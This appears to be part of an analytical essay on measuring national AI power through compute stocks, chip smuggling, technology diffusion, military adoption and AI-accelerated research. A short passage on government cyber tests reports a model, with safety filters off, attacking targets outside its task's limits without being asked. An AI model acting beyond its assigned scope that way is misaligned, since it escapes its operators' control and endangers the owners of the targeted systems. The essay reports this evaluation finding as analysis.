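A count of compute would also register an advantage sooner than the other measures. An imported chip adds nothing to GDP when it arrives, but it adds to the compute stock as soon as it is running.

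### How to build a compute stock

Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. They divide the number of operations a chip can do per second, at its peak, by the number for an H100. Here is the calculation for an invented state:

| Type of chip | Number of chips | Speed relative to an H100 | H100-equivalents |
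|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 100,000 | 2.5 | 250,000 |
| Standard | 200,000 | 1 | 200,000 |
| Slowed for export | 400,000 | 0.15 | 60,000 |
| **Total** | **700,000** | | **510,000** |

Real chips differ this much. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, uses a ratio of about 2.5 for Nvidia's B200 and about 0.15 for the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export controls.

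The H20 also shows that a count in H100-equivalents can understate a state's capacity for inference, which is running a trained model. The chip is slow at arithmetic but has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at inference. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which add only 224,000 H100-equivalents to ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million for China. If each one counted as a full H100, the total would be about 4.1 million. So a state's stock can be nearly 50% larger when measured for inference than for training.

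Counting chips is harder than converting them. One method is to estimate how many AI chips companies sell or ship, as *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) does for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. This gives the best world total, since a few companies design most of the chips, but sales figures don't show which country a chip ended up in. Epoch AI, which publishes the data, adds that chips may take more time to install after delivery.

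Pilz and colleagues instead searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public sources for individual systems, then looked up each one's chips, owner, location and starting date. Their list shows where chips are, but it leaves out any system that nobody has written about.

Power capacity can fill some of the gaps, because outsiders can often find out how much electricity a data centre can draw. Colossus used about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so a 150 MW site would hold about 100,000 of the same chips. Newer chips do more with the same power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that by December 2025 OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 MW. If each of those is worth 2.5 H100s, a 150 MW site like Abilene would have nearly 190,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who knew the power but not the chips could be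 wrong by a factor of almost two.

The newest method uses trade records. *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI's page of national estimates, describes a database that combines customs records from around the world with domestic production figures.

### What the national estimates show

| Estimate | Date | United States | China | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | March 2025 | 75% | 15% | Known AI supercomputers, by location |
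| Epoch AI | 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | About 10% | AI chips, by the country they ended up in |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | No estimate | 14% (9–24%) | Compute that Chinese firms own or rent |

(ChinaTalk's shares are its estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and its 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, divided by a world total of 20 million.)

All three put the United States far ahead or are consistent with that, but they are much less reliable on the size of its lead. Pilz and colleagues think they found only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, though they believe the distribution is broadly representative. If they found 10 percent of China's capacity and 15 percent of every other country's, China's true share would be 21 percent and the American share 70 percent. If they instead found 30 percent of China's, its true share would be 8 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026), whose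 staff used Epoch AI's data on such systems, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little information is public.

The customs data cover far more chips, but they give a running total since 2022, which changes slowly. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, reports the yearly figures, with the American share of new compute at 60 to 63 percent from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. It also puts China's share of the world's AI chips at 18 percent by number but less than 10 percent by performance. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's records of who owns chips and puts China's share at around 11 percent in gigawatts. A share of "compute" quoted without a unit could refer to any of these measures.

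Another widely quoted figure is that the United States has about 16 times as much compute as China. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives this as the ratio of total computing power, but the customs data imply a ratio of about seven. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade-press report on a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says the 16-fold advantage is in training compute. That makes more sense, because the same study puts China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, and a 16-fold lead in total compute would give the United States 74 million. Stanford HAI's world total is 17.1 million, growing 3.3-fold a year. If that was the figure at the end of 2025, the whole world had only about 46 million by October 2026.

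Chinese sources often measure computing capacity in exaflops, or billions of billions of operations per second. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a projection of 2,576.5 exaflops for the year. Chips work faster when they calculate with less precise numbers, and the article doesn't give the precision. The projection equals about 2.6 million H100 chips if it refers to 16-bit numbers, but half that many if it refers to 8-bit numbers.

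Some published rankings are plainly wrong. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* gives the United States 39.7 million H100-equivalents, more than twice Stanford HAI's total for the world. A similar ranking on the chart site Voronoi puts the United Arab Emirates second, with more than 23 million from about 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to be as fast as 120 H100s. The rankings probably include planned data centres, but Voronoi's would still mislead a reader about whether China is a serious rival, because it gives China 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fiftieth of the Emirati total.

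The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI* quotes a note from the investment bank Morgan Stanley suggesting that investors may begin to assess countries by their "Gross Domestic Intelligence" (GDI), meaning resources such as chips, networking equipment and data centres. The shares reported alongside the idea, about 75 percent for the United States and 10 percent for China, come from Epoch AI, not the bank. As press reports describe it, GDI is a new label for existing compute statistics and has no formula of its own.

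"Gross" is accurate because GDI subtracts no costs. "Intelligence" fits badly, since GDI counts a chip the same whether it runs an excellent model, a poor one or nothing. "Domestic" is accurate only if location is what matters. DigitalToday reports that the European Union, Norway and Japan follow the United States and China in the ranking, which gives a reason to doubt that it is.

### Where chips stand, who owns them and who can cut them off

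Norway has a population of under six million, and few people would call it an AI power. Its cheap hydroelectricity probably attracts foreign companies that need somewhere to put their chips. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI announced plans for a data centre in northern Norway that a British company, Nscale, and a Norwegian one, Aker, would own. It would use chips that Nvidia designs in California and has made in Taiwan.

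A count by location credits Norway with all of that data centre's compute, and a count by ownership would split it between Britain and Norway. The main user would be American. In a dispute, each party could do something different with it:

| Party | What it could do |
|---|---|
| Norway's government | Cut off the power or seize the building |
| The companies that own the chips | Refuse to serve a customer |
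| The company that rents them | Move its models and data elsewhere |
| The American government | Forbid American companies to use the site or send it new chips |

Hosting the chips gives Norway some power. If it seized them, it could run models that anyone can download, at least until it needed replacement parts. But it would lose access to the tenant's own models and probably any future investment, so Norway gains much more from collecting rent on the compute than it would from seizing it.

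Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) applies a similar distinction to the whole industry. It divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which of them each country's companies control and which take place on its soil. Swiss companies are linked to nine elements, but Switzerland hosts only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one, while Vietnam hosts four. The report adds that neither kind of link is enough to show that a government has control.

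Phillips-Robins and colleagues give more weight to location, arguing that the countries that host the data centres will shape who controls AI and how people use it. They put the United States at around 75 percent of high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union at less than 5 percent. Their own evidence suggests that companies matter at least as much, because Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than twice China's share in the customs data. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025. Epoch AI warns that its ownership figures do not show who uses the chips, because many companies that build frontier models own few chips and rent from these five or others.

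Hosting shares can also change quickly, so they are an unreliable basis for long-run comparisons. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months to go from approval to operating chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. In their financial model, the United States is the second most attractive of ten countries for a new data centre, but a one-year delay there would drop it to fifth.

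They also give a good reason not to count every chip equally. Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's planned data centre in the Emirates. A chip within range of a hostile country's drones adds as much to a compute stock as one in Texas, but it might be destroyed in the first week of a war in which it was needed.

In a long contest, control over the supply of new chips may matter more than any of this. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a state with 10 percent of the world's compute could get no more chips, its share would fall to 3 percent in a year, even if it kept every chip it had. China is in some danger of this. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't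 buy foreign memory chips. The United States depends on factories in Taiwan, but Epoch AI calculates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply.

### Rented and smuggled chips

Suppose a Chinese company rents 100,000 American-designed chips in Johor, Malaysia. The chips count toward Malaysia's capacity if measured by location and toward China's if measured by use, but the American government may be able to end the arrangement.

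ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's compute was in foreign data centres in November 2026. For clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, it puts the share at a third, or the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. The paper presents these figures as illustrative, but they are consistent with the Institute for Progress's estimate that China rents about 1 million of its 4.6 million H100-equivalents.

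On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk calculates that every 10 percent of China's rented compute the rule stops would put China's frontier compute a bit more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. Stopping half would add five or six months.

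So China's compute depends partly on how strictly an American department enforces its own rule, and ChinaTalk is unsure that the department will enforce it. Rented chips add to China's capacity in peacetime, but China might lose many of them within days in a confrontation with the United States, when a measure of power matters most.

Smuggled chips raise the opposite problem, because China controls them but sales records don't list them as Chinese. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total.

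Epoch AI reached this range by estimating the number of smuggled chips at two stages, when they leave a legitimate supply chain and when they are sold in China. The first estimate uses allegations of diversion, corrected for false reports and undetected cases. The second uses the number of dealers in China and how much they sell. The two estimates overlap substantially, which is reassuring, though both could miss a channel that no journalist or investigator has found.

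Customs records provide separate evidence. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

If 660,000 is a third of China's total, the other two-thirds come to about 1.3 million. Adding the low and high estimates of smuggling to that gives a total between 1.6 million and 2.9 million. Uncertainty about smuggling alone could therefore change the estimate of China's stock by a factor of almost two.

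### Idle chips and old chips

ChinaTalk also tried to estimate China's stock from demand, in a companion article with the same title by Nick Corvino. He calculated that the chatbots, business software, video generators, surveillance cameras and other services that run on AI in China would keep roughly 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Chips in use are busy only about 55 percent of the time, so these services need about 431,000. He added 128,000 for training, for a total of around 558,000.

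Corvino then assumed that only 20 percent of the country's whole fleet is operating at a given moment, which gives

**558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million**

This matches the estimate that a colleague had made independently by counting chips. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Corvino considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible. At 10 percent the estimate would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent, 1.9 million.

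If 20 percent is about right, most of China's chips are in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet fully online. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, also describes the allocation of AI chips to companies there as inefficient. A compute stock counts all these chips in full, so it overstates what a state is doing with AI now, but it is a reasonable measure of what the state could do in an emergency. Some idle chips could be working within days, though others may sit in clusters too small and scattered to train a large model.

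Old chips cause less trouble than one might expect. A running total of sales includes chips that have since failed, but when capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, nearly all of it is new. Chips more than four years old make up less than 1 percent of the total:

**1 ÷ 3.3⁴ ≈ 0.8 percent**

If growth slowed to 30 percent a year, chips that old would eventually make up 35 percent of the total, and analysts would need to know how long chips last. Publication delays are a bigger problem. Compute data published four years late, as the latest CINC scores were, would leave out 99 percent of the world's chips.

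### Better methods

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given quality with less computation, for example by choosing better training data. A state that is behind on these methods can make up for it with more chips:

**compute needed, relative to the rival's = (yearly gain in efficiency)^(years behind)**

If efficiency improves threefold a year, a state whose methods are six months behind its rival's needs about 1.7 times (3^0.5) as much compute to train an equally good model.

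The true rate is uncertain. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about four times a year.

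We can derive a more recent estimate of efficiency gains from the Institute for Progress's study. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that the study found a 16-fold advantage in training compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months if China couldn't copy American models. This suggests that compute and efficiency together improve 16-fold in 13 months, or about 13-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues estimate that compute in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. Dividing 13 by those rates gives an efficiency gain of 2.6- to 3.2-fold a year. The calculation is rough, but it fits the older estimates.

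| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed if 6 months behind | If 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.3 times the rival's | 1.8 times |
| 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 5.3 times | 2.3 times | 5.3 times |

A lead of a few months in methods could easily reverse the order of two states with nearly equal stocks of compute, but it could not make up for a large gap. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a state with a seventh of its rival's compute would have to be 21 months ahead in methods to train equally good models, assuming that both devote the same share of their compute to training.

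Copying weakens the link further. The Institute for Progress puts the actual American lead at about 6.5 months, half of what the compute gap implies. It attributes much of the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. China has rejected American accusations that its developers do this maliciously. Distillation gives a state better models without more compute, but the state still needs chips to run them. A count of compute may therefore overstate the leader's advantage in model quality while giving a fair idea of its advantage in how many copies it can run.

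More training compute doesn't always make a better model, even within one company. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more capable than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train. OpenAI had found that it gained more from extending the later stages of training, in which a model practises on problems, than from enlarging the first stage. A measure based on the compute behind each country's best model might have shown a decline for the United States that summer.

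A national count of chips would not have led to that mistake, because OpenAI was adding chips throughout, but it would not have registered the better method either. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's later models to use more training compute again, so the episode doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering.

### Is compute the new steel?

The Correlates of War Project chose steel because industrial states needed it for railways, factories and warships, and because statisticians could count it in tons. Computing capacity is similarly necessary for AI and can also be counted. It is a much better measure than data centres' electricity use, because the same amount of electricity yields more computation each year.

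One way to see the difference is to add compute to CINC as a seventh component. The invented state from earlier had six shares that add up to 70 percent and a score of 11.7. If it had 75 percent of the world's compute, its new score would be

**(70 + 75) ÷ 7 ≈ 20.7 percent**

It would score 11.4 if it instead had 10 percent of the world's compute. The revised index would respond strongly to a lead in AI, whereas hosting all the world's data centres added only about a tenth of a point to the original score. It might respond too strongly. Equal weights would make 1 percent of the world's compute count as much as 1 percent of its soldiers, and we cannot tell from past conflicts whether that is too much or too little.

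The project would also have to decide which country to credit with computing capacity. It credits steel to the country that produces it, and the same rule for chips would give most of the world's total to Taiwan.

Compute also shares steel's main weaknesses. Just as a ton of steel counts the same in a bicycle as in a battleship, an H100-equivalent counts the same whether it is used to recommend videos or to look for flaws in a rival's electricity grid. Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian argues that many claims about China's lead in AI mistake resources for useful capabilities, which is a version of Kitchen's vehicle fallacy.

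How widely people use AI barely affects how much compute a country needs. Corvino estimates that 300 million casual users in China, who might ask for a quick translation or apply a photo filter, need only about 1,000 H100-equivalents in total. If they all stopped, China's stock of compute would stay the same and demand for it would hardly fall. A count of chips would also be the same for an army that has learned to plan with AI and one that has left identical hardware in a warehouse.

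Compute is a gross measure, too. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI compute rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, and most of those companies have customers. A government could commandeer their chips, but the banks, hospitals and factories that relied on them would have to manage without them. A net measure would subtract the compute that a country needs to keep its economy running, and that amount will grow as more businesses depend on AI.

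Nobody publishes such a figure. The compute a government already uses for its own purposes would be a rough substitute, but it is even harder to observe than the total. Corvino assigns 45,000 H100-equivalents to China's government surveillance, military-related work and industrial systems combined, less than 2 percent of his estimate of the country's stock. He has less confidence in this number than in any of his others.

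## Is an AI lead power before it is widely used?

Unused chips and models don't help a country win anything, which suggests a serious objection to the complaint that the older indices mismeasure AI. Suppose a state develops a much better model than its rival has, but its factories, ministries and army carry on as before for the next three years. Its CINC score doesn't change and its GDP rises only slightly. If the state can't yet do anything new with the model, both measures are right, and anyone who counted the model as power when it was released was wrong.

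### Invention and spread

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has worked out this argument most fully. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which have uses throughout the economy, keep improving for decades, and bring large benefits only after other changes. For example, a factory laid out around one big steam engine gained little from an electric motor until its owner rebuilt the factory with a motor on each machine.

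Ding argues that general-purpose technologies have their largest effects decades after their invention, through modest gains in a great many industries. In his view, they favour the country that spreads the technology most widely, even if another country invented it. He said on the Sinica Podcast that leadership depends less on brilliant Silicon Valleys than on "who can create the most robust diffusion channels". Many scholars of great powers have instead assumed that countries became powerful through the early profits from being first to dominate a new industry, such as cotton textiles or chemicals.

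A head start in a technology may be worth little if a rival adopts it faster. Suppose a technology raises the output of every firm that adopts it by 50 percent. In the country that invents it, firms producing 1 percent of output adopt it each year. A rival country starts five years later, but firms producing 3 percent of its output adopt it each year. When the rival starts, the inventor's output is up by 2.5 percent, its largest lead. The rival catches up two and a half years later. Twenty years after the inventor started, the rival's output is up by 22.5 percent and the inventor's by 10 percent.

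Ding attributes such differences in speed mainly to education. A few brilliant scientists can invent a technology, but installing it in thousands of firms takes many competent engineers.

### American machine shops and German chemists

One of Ding's historical cases is the period from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. A list of breakthroughs would have made Germany look like the stronger challenger. Germany had better scientists and was well ahead of the United States in chemistry, and by 1913 its firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes.

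The United States was better at spreading machine tools. In older workshops, a skilled fitter filed each part to fit its neighbours, so a part from one gun wouldn't fit another. American government armouries developed machines that cut metal accurately enough for a part to fit any gun of the same model. Mechanics then took these methods to makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. Ding attributes this spread to the training of mechanical engineers, including at the colleges that Congress supported with land grants from 1862, and to the engineering societies that agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts.

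Angus Maddison's estimates of GDP fit this account well for Britain but less well for Germany:

| American figure as a multiple of | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's GDP | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Britain's GDP per person | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| Germany's GDP | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Germany's GDP per person | 1.33 | 1.45 |

Output per person is the better test of Ding's theory, because the American population also grew much faster than Britain's or Germany's. American output per person rose by about 40 percent relative to Britain's but by only 9 percent relative to Germany's, so the American economy outgrew Germany's mostly because its population grew faster. Machine tools may have mattered more than dyes, but they made only a modest difference between the United States and Germany.

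The case supports the older indices. By 1913 CINC ranked the United States first, well ahead of Germany and Britain, although it counted neither machine tools nor dyes. It registered the large amounts of steel and coal that an economy full of machine shops used.

But German chemistry soon mattered in a way that no one would have predicted from CINC or Ding's theory. In 1913 BASF opened the first plant to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, using a process that Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch had developed. When war began the next year, the British navy cut Germany off from the Chilean nitrate it needed for explosives. Synthetic nitrogen, much of it from a handful of plants, helped Germany keep fighting for four years. Germany still lost, so the invention didn't make up for its enemies' greater resources, but it helped prolong the war even though it hadn't spread through the economy.

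### China's diffusion deficit

If spreading technology matters more than inventing it, then counts of patents, papers and breakthroughs will overrate a country that invents well but spreads technology poorly. Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argues that this has happened with China and supports the argument with two earlier cases. The United States of the late nineteenth century looked unimpressive as an inventor but adopted technology widely. The Soviet Union after the Second World War had excellent scientists, but its factories were slow to use their discoveries.

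Ding sorts the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a yearly ranking of countries, by whether they describe creating technology or spreading it. China ranks far higher on creating it. Ding's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) defines the neglected ability as spreading and adopting innovations "across productive processes" after they first appear.

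Most of these data predate ChatGPT, so they show how China has handled technology in general rather than AI. AI may also spread faster than machine tools did. A factory owner in 1890 had to buy a milling machine and find someone who could run it, while a firm today can rent an AI model in an afternoon. But Ding's theory is about reorganising the firm around the technology, which is still slow.

His theory also concerns economic growth over decades. It gives a good reason not to panic when a rival releases a better model, but it is little help in judging what the rival could do with that model next month.

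### Armies that can't use what they buy

A country's firms may adopt AI quickly while its armed forces do not. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that an armed force needs both the money to buy new technology and the capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates in order to adopt a new way of fighting. Rich armed forces often lack that capacity, especially if the change would threaten the officers who run them.

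The aircraft carrier is his best-known example. Britain's Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but because it was the best in the world at using battleships, it saw carriers mainly as a source of planes to spot targets for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union later knew this too, but spent decades trying to master carrier warfare and failed.

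Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Software that sorts drone footage is easy to adopt because it helps people do jobs they already have. Replacing expensive crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones is much harder in an air force run by fighter pilots. He also expected AI from commercial companies to spread quickly between countries, which would shrink any lead. He expected AI that comes from military research or needs very expensive computing to stay with its developers for longer. He was writing about systems built for a single task, but these distinctions still seem sensible.

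Recent evidence from the United States supports him. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) draws on interviews and his service as an Army aviation officer to describe eight barriers, including technical problems, culture, testing and the need for human approval. The Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

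Steckler also gives figures for Maven, the system American forces use to find and process targets. According to an official, image recognition raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude, Anthropic's model, raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. If Maven had sustained 5,000 a day, it would have processed 190,000 in that time. Something other than processing speed must have limited the campaign, such as the number of aircraft, the time needed for approval or a shortage of targets worth hitting. Steckler adds that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success.

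Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, also attributes the American gap in military AI to institutions rather than technology. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, argues that success depends on how broadly an armed force integrates a capability, not on who fields the most advanced system first. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report that a senior Pentagon official also thinks the department has deployed too little AI. His job is to promote new technology, which gives him a reason to say so, but his view fits the rest of the evidence.

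Some military uses spread faster. Steckler cites a 2025 finding that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets in Ukraine from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, although the strikes remained imprecise. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for about $300 per drone. The technology spread quickly partly because Ukraine already had the drones and pilots and urgently needed anything that worked.

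Steckler thinks a total war with a peer would lower most of the American barriers, but that by then it might be too late to adapt. Drone production depends on Chinese components that have no substitutes yet, and new doctrine and training take time. A measure that ignores unused military AI is therefore a fair guide to what an army could do this week, but a worse one to what it could do after a year of total war.

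### How far AI has spread in business

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI in any business function. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the share that had done so rose from about 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026. At that rate, half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031. Adoption often speeds up after a technology has been shown to work, so that point could easily come sooner. But the survey measure overstates how much firms rely on AI, because it counts a bakery that asks a chatbot for a slogan the same as a bank that has automated its loan department.

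McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* gives a better idea of how deeply companies use AI. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent were expanding their use of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Profit is an imperfect test, since competition can pass the savings on to customers, and firms may be at the bottom of a productivity J-curve, where the gains from a new technology have yet to appear. Still, if agents were already transforming large companies, more of them would probably report an effect on profit.

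Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). An index of downloads would therefore show hardly any of the large advantage that an index of code would show.

A bottleneck would explain much of the difference. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

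**1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)**

A 180 percent rise means coding became 2.8 times as fast. Releases rose by 30 percent, which fits the formula if coding is about 36 percent of the work behind a release. The rest includes deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what breaks. If that share is right, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 percent unless AI also sped up the other steps.

These findings support the objection. American firms have access to some of the best models in the world, yet most don't use them, and many that do have gained little from them. A measure that has barely moved is probably about right for the economy as a whole.

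### Attacks that need few operators

A single agency with a good model and enough chips could break into a rival's computer networks, even if businesses in its own country had not adopted AI.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced AI models by measuring how far they get in attacks on simulated computer networks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found that models' ability to do this unaided was ahead of its earlier trend. In September the institute reported on an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with its anti-hacking filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they get from someone else, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6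 Sol, an OpenAI model already in use.

Both models become more dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. If each run is independent, the chance of at least one success is:

| Number of runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 29% |
| 10 | 48% | 97% |
| 50 | 96% | Almost 100% |

An attacker with the weaker model needs about five runs to match one run of the stronger model, so more compute can make up for a worse model. But if a failed attempt alerts the defenders and the attacker gets only one try, the better model is worth much more.

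These percentages are not a good estimate of a state's chance of success. Real networks may have people watching them, which simulations may lack. Astra also carried out the attack without being asked, against targets outside the limits of its task. Militaries would not want a weapon that chooses its own targets, so some of this ability is a liability until developers can control it. A break-in is also only the first step in the causal chain that Kitchen asks analysts to trace. Blacking out a city for a week might make a government back down or retaliate.

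Defence is different, because the defender has to fix flaws in every power company, hospital and ministry that a rival might attack. A model that finds those flaws is of little use to a hospital that takes six months to install a repair. A state could therefore have the best models and still be more exposed to attack than a rival that uses ordinary ones more widely. Ding's theory fits the defence of networks well, but not attacks on them.

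### AI that speeds up AI research

The companies that train frontier models employ a tiny part of the workforce. If AI made their research much faster, a small lead could become a large one before most of the economy had changed.

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make these ratings, and it has an interest in making its product look capable.

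Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The bottleneck formula suggests why both can be true. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. Doubling the pace would require AI to take over at least half the work, however fast it was. This is only a rough guide, because leading a project doesn't necessarily remove its share of the work. Experiments also have to wait for chips, and faster coding doesn't provide more of them.

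Kirgis and colleagues ran an independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running on an Anthropic model. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, but they fit the idea that AI is now good at the engineering in research and poor at the judgement.

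Anthropic's finding is more convincing than its figures for code, because it concerns the result rather than one of the inputs. But it may not hold for long. The share rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months and could pass half within another year, and the formula's limit would then no longer rule out a doubling.

Doubling the leader's pace of AI progress would matter a great deal for the power gap. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, close to the Institute for Progress's estimate of the United States' lead over China, and starts to advance twice as fast as its rival. Measured at the rival's pace, it is 18 months ahead after one year and 30 months ahead after two. GDP would include the new chips and any sales, but GDP alone would not be enough to distinguish a growing AI lead from an ordinary investment boom.

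### Where a slow index goes wrong

Whether a lead is already power depends largely on how many people have to change how they work before anyone can use it.

| Use of AI | Who has to change | Error if an index hardly moves at first |
|---|---|---|
| Raising output across the economy | Workers and managers in millions of firms | Small |
| Fighting with autonomous drones | Commanders, trainers and suppliers | Small in peacetime, larger in a long war |
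| Protecting a country's networks | Every organisation that runs one | Small for the gain, but the index misses the danger |
| Breaking into a rival's networks | One agency | Potentially large |
| Speeding up AI research | A few companies | Small now, large if the pace doubles |

The objection holds for the uses of AI that would make a country richer, and most uses are of this kind. It also shows that counting chips or ranking models has the opposite fault, because these measures credit a state with gains that may take 20 years to arrive or that a rival may get first.

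An AI lead can be power before it is widely used if a small organisation can use a better model at once. In that case, a measure that registers the lead late has missed power that already existed. A state could use its model to break into a rival's electricity grid, use that access to win a dispute, and lose its lead in AI within a year, all before the next edition of the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC).

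Nor does the objection excuse CINC once AI has spread, because CINC would still deduct points for every soldier that a machine replaced.

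## How well can governments see the AI gap now?

A government that doesn't trust steel, GDP or chip counts as a guide to AI can test the models themselves. The United States does this through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and Britain through its AI Security Institute (UK AISI). NIST says CAISI's tasks include assessing adversaries' AI systems and the state of international competition.

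These tests measure how good a country's models are. They reveal little about the other two sources of an AI-based advantage, which are how many copies of those models the country can run and how well its people use them.

### Turning test scores into one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. New models soon master an old benchmark, so no single one can compare models over many years. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), adapts a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which is how sharply scores rise as models improve. The model's expected score is

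**1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Software finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one make it possible to place the two on the same scale. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

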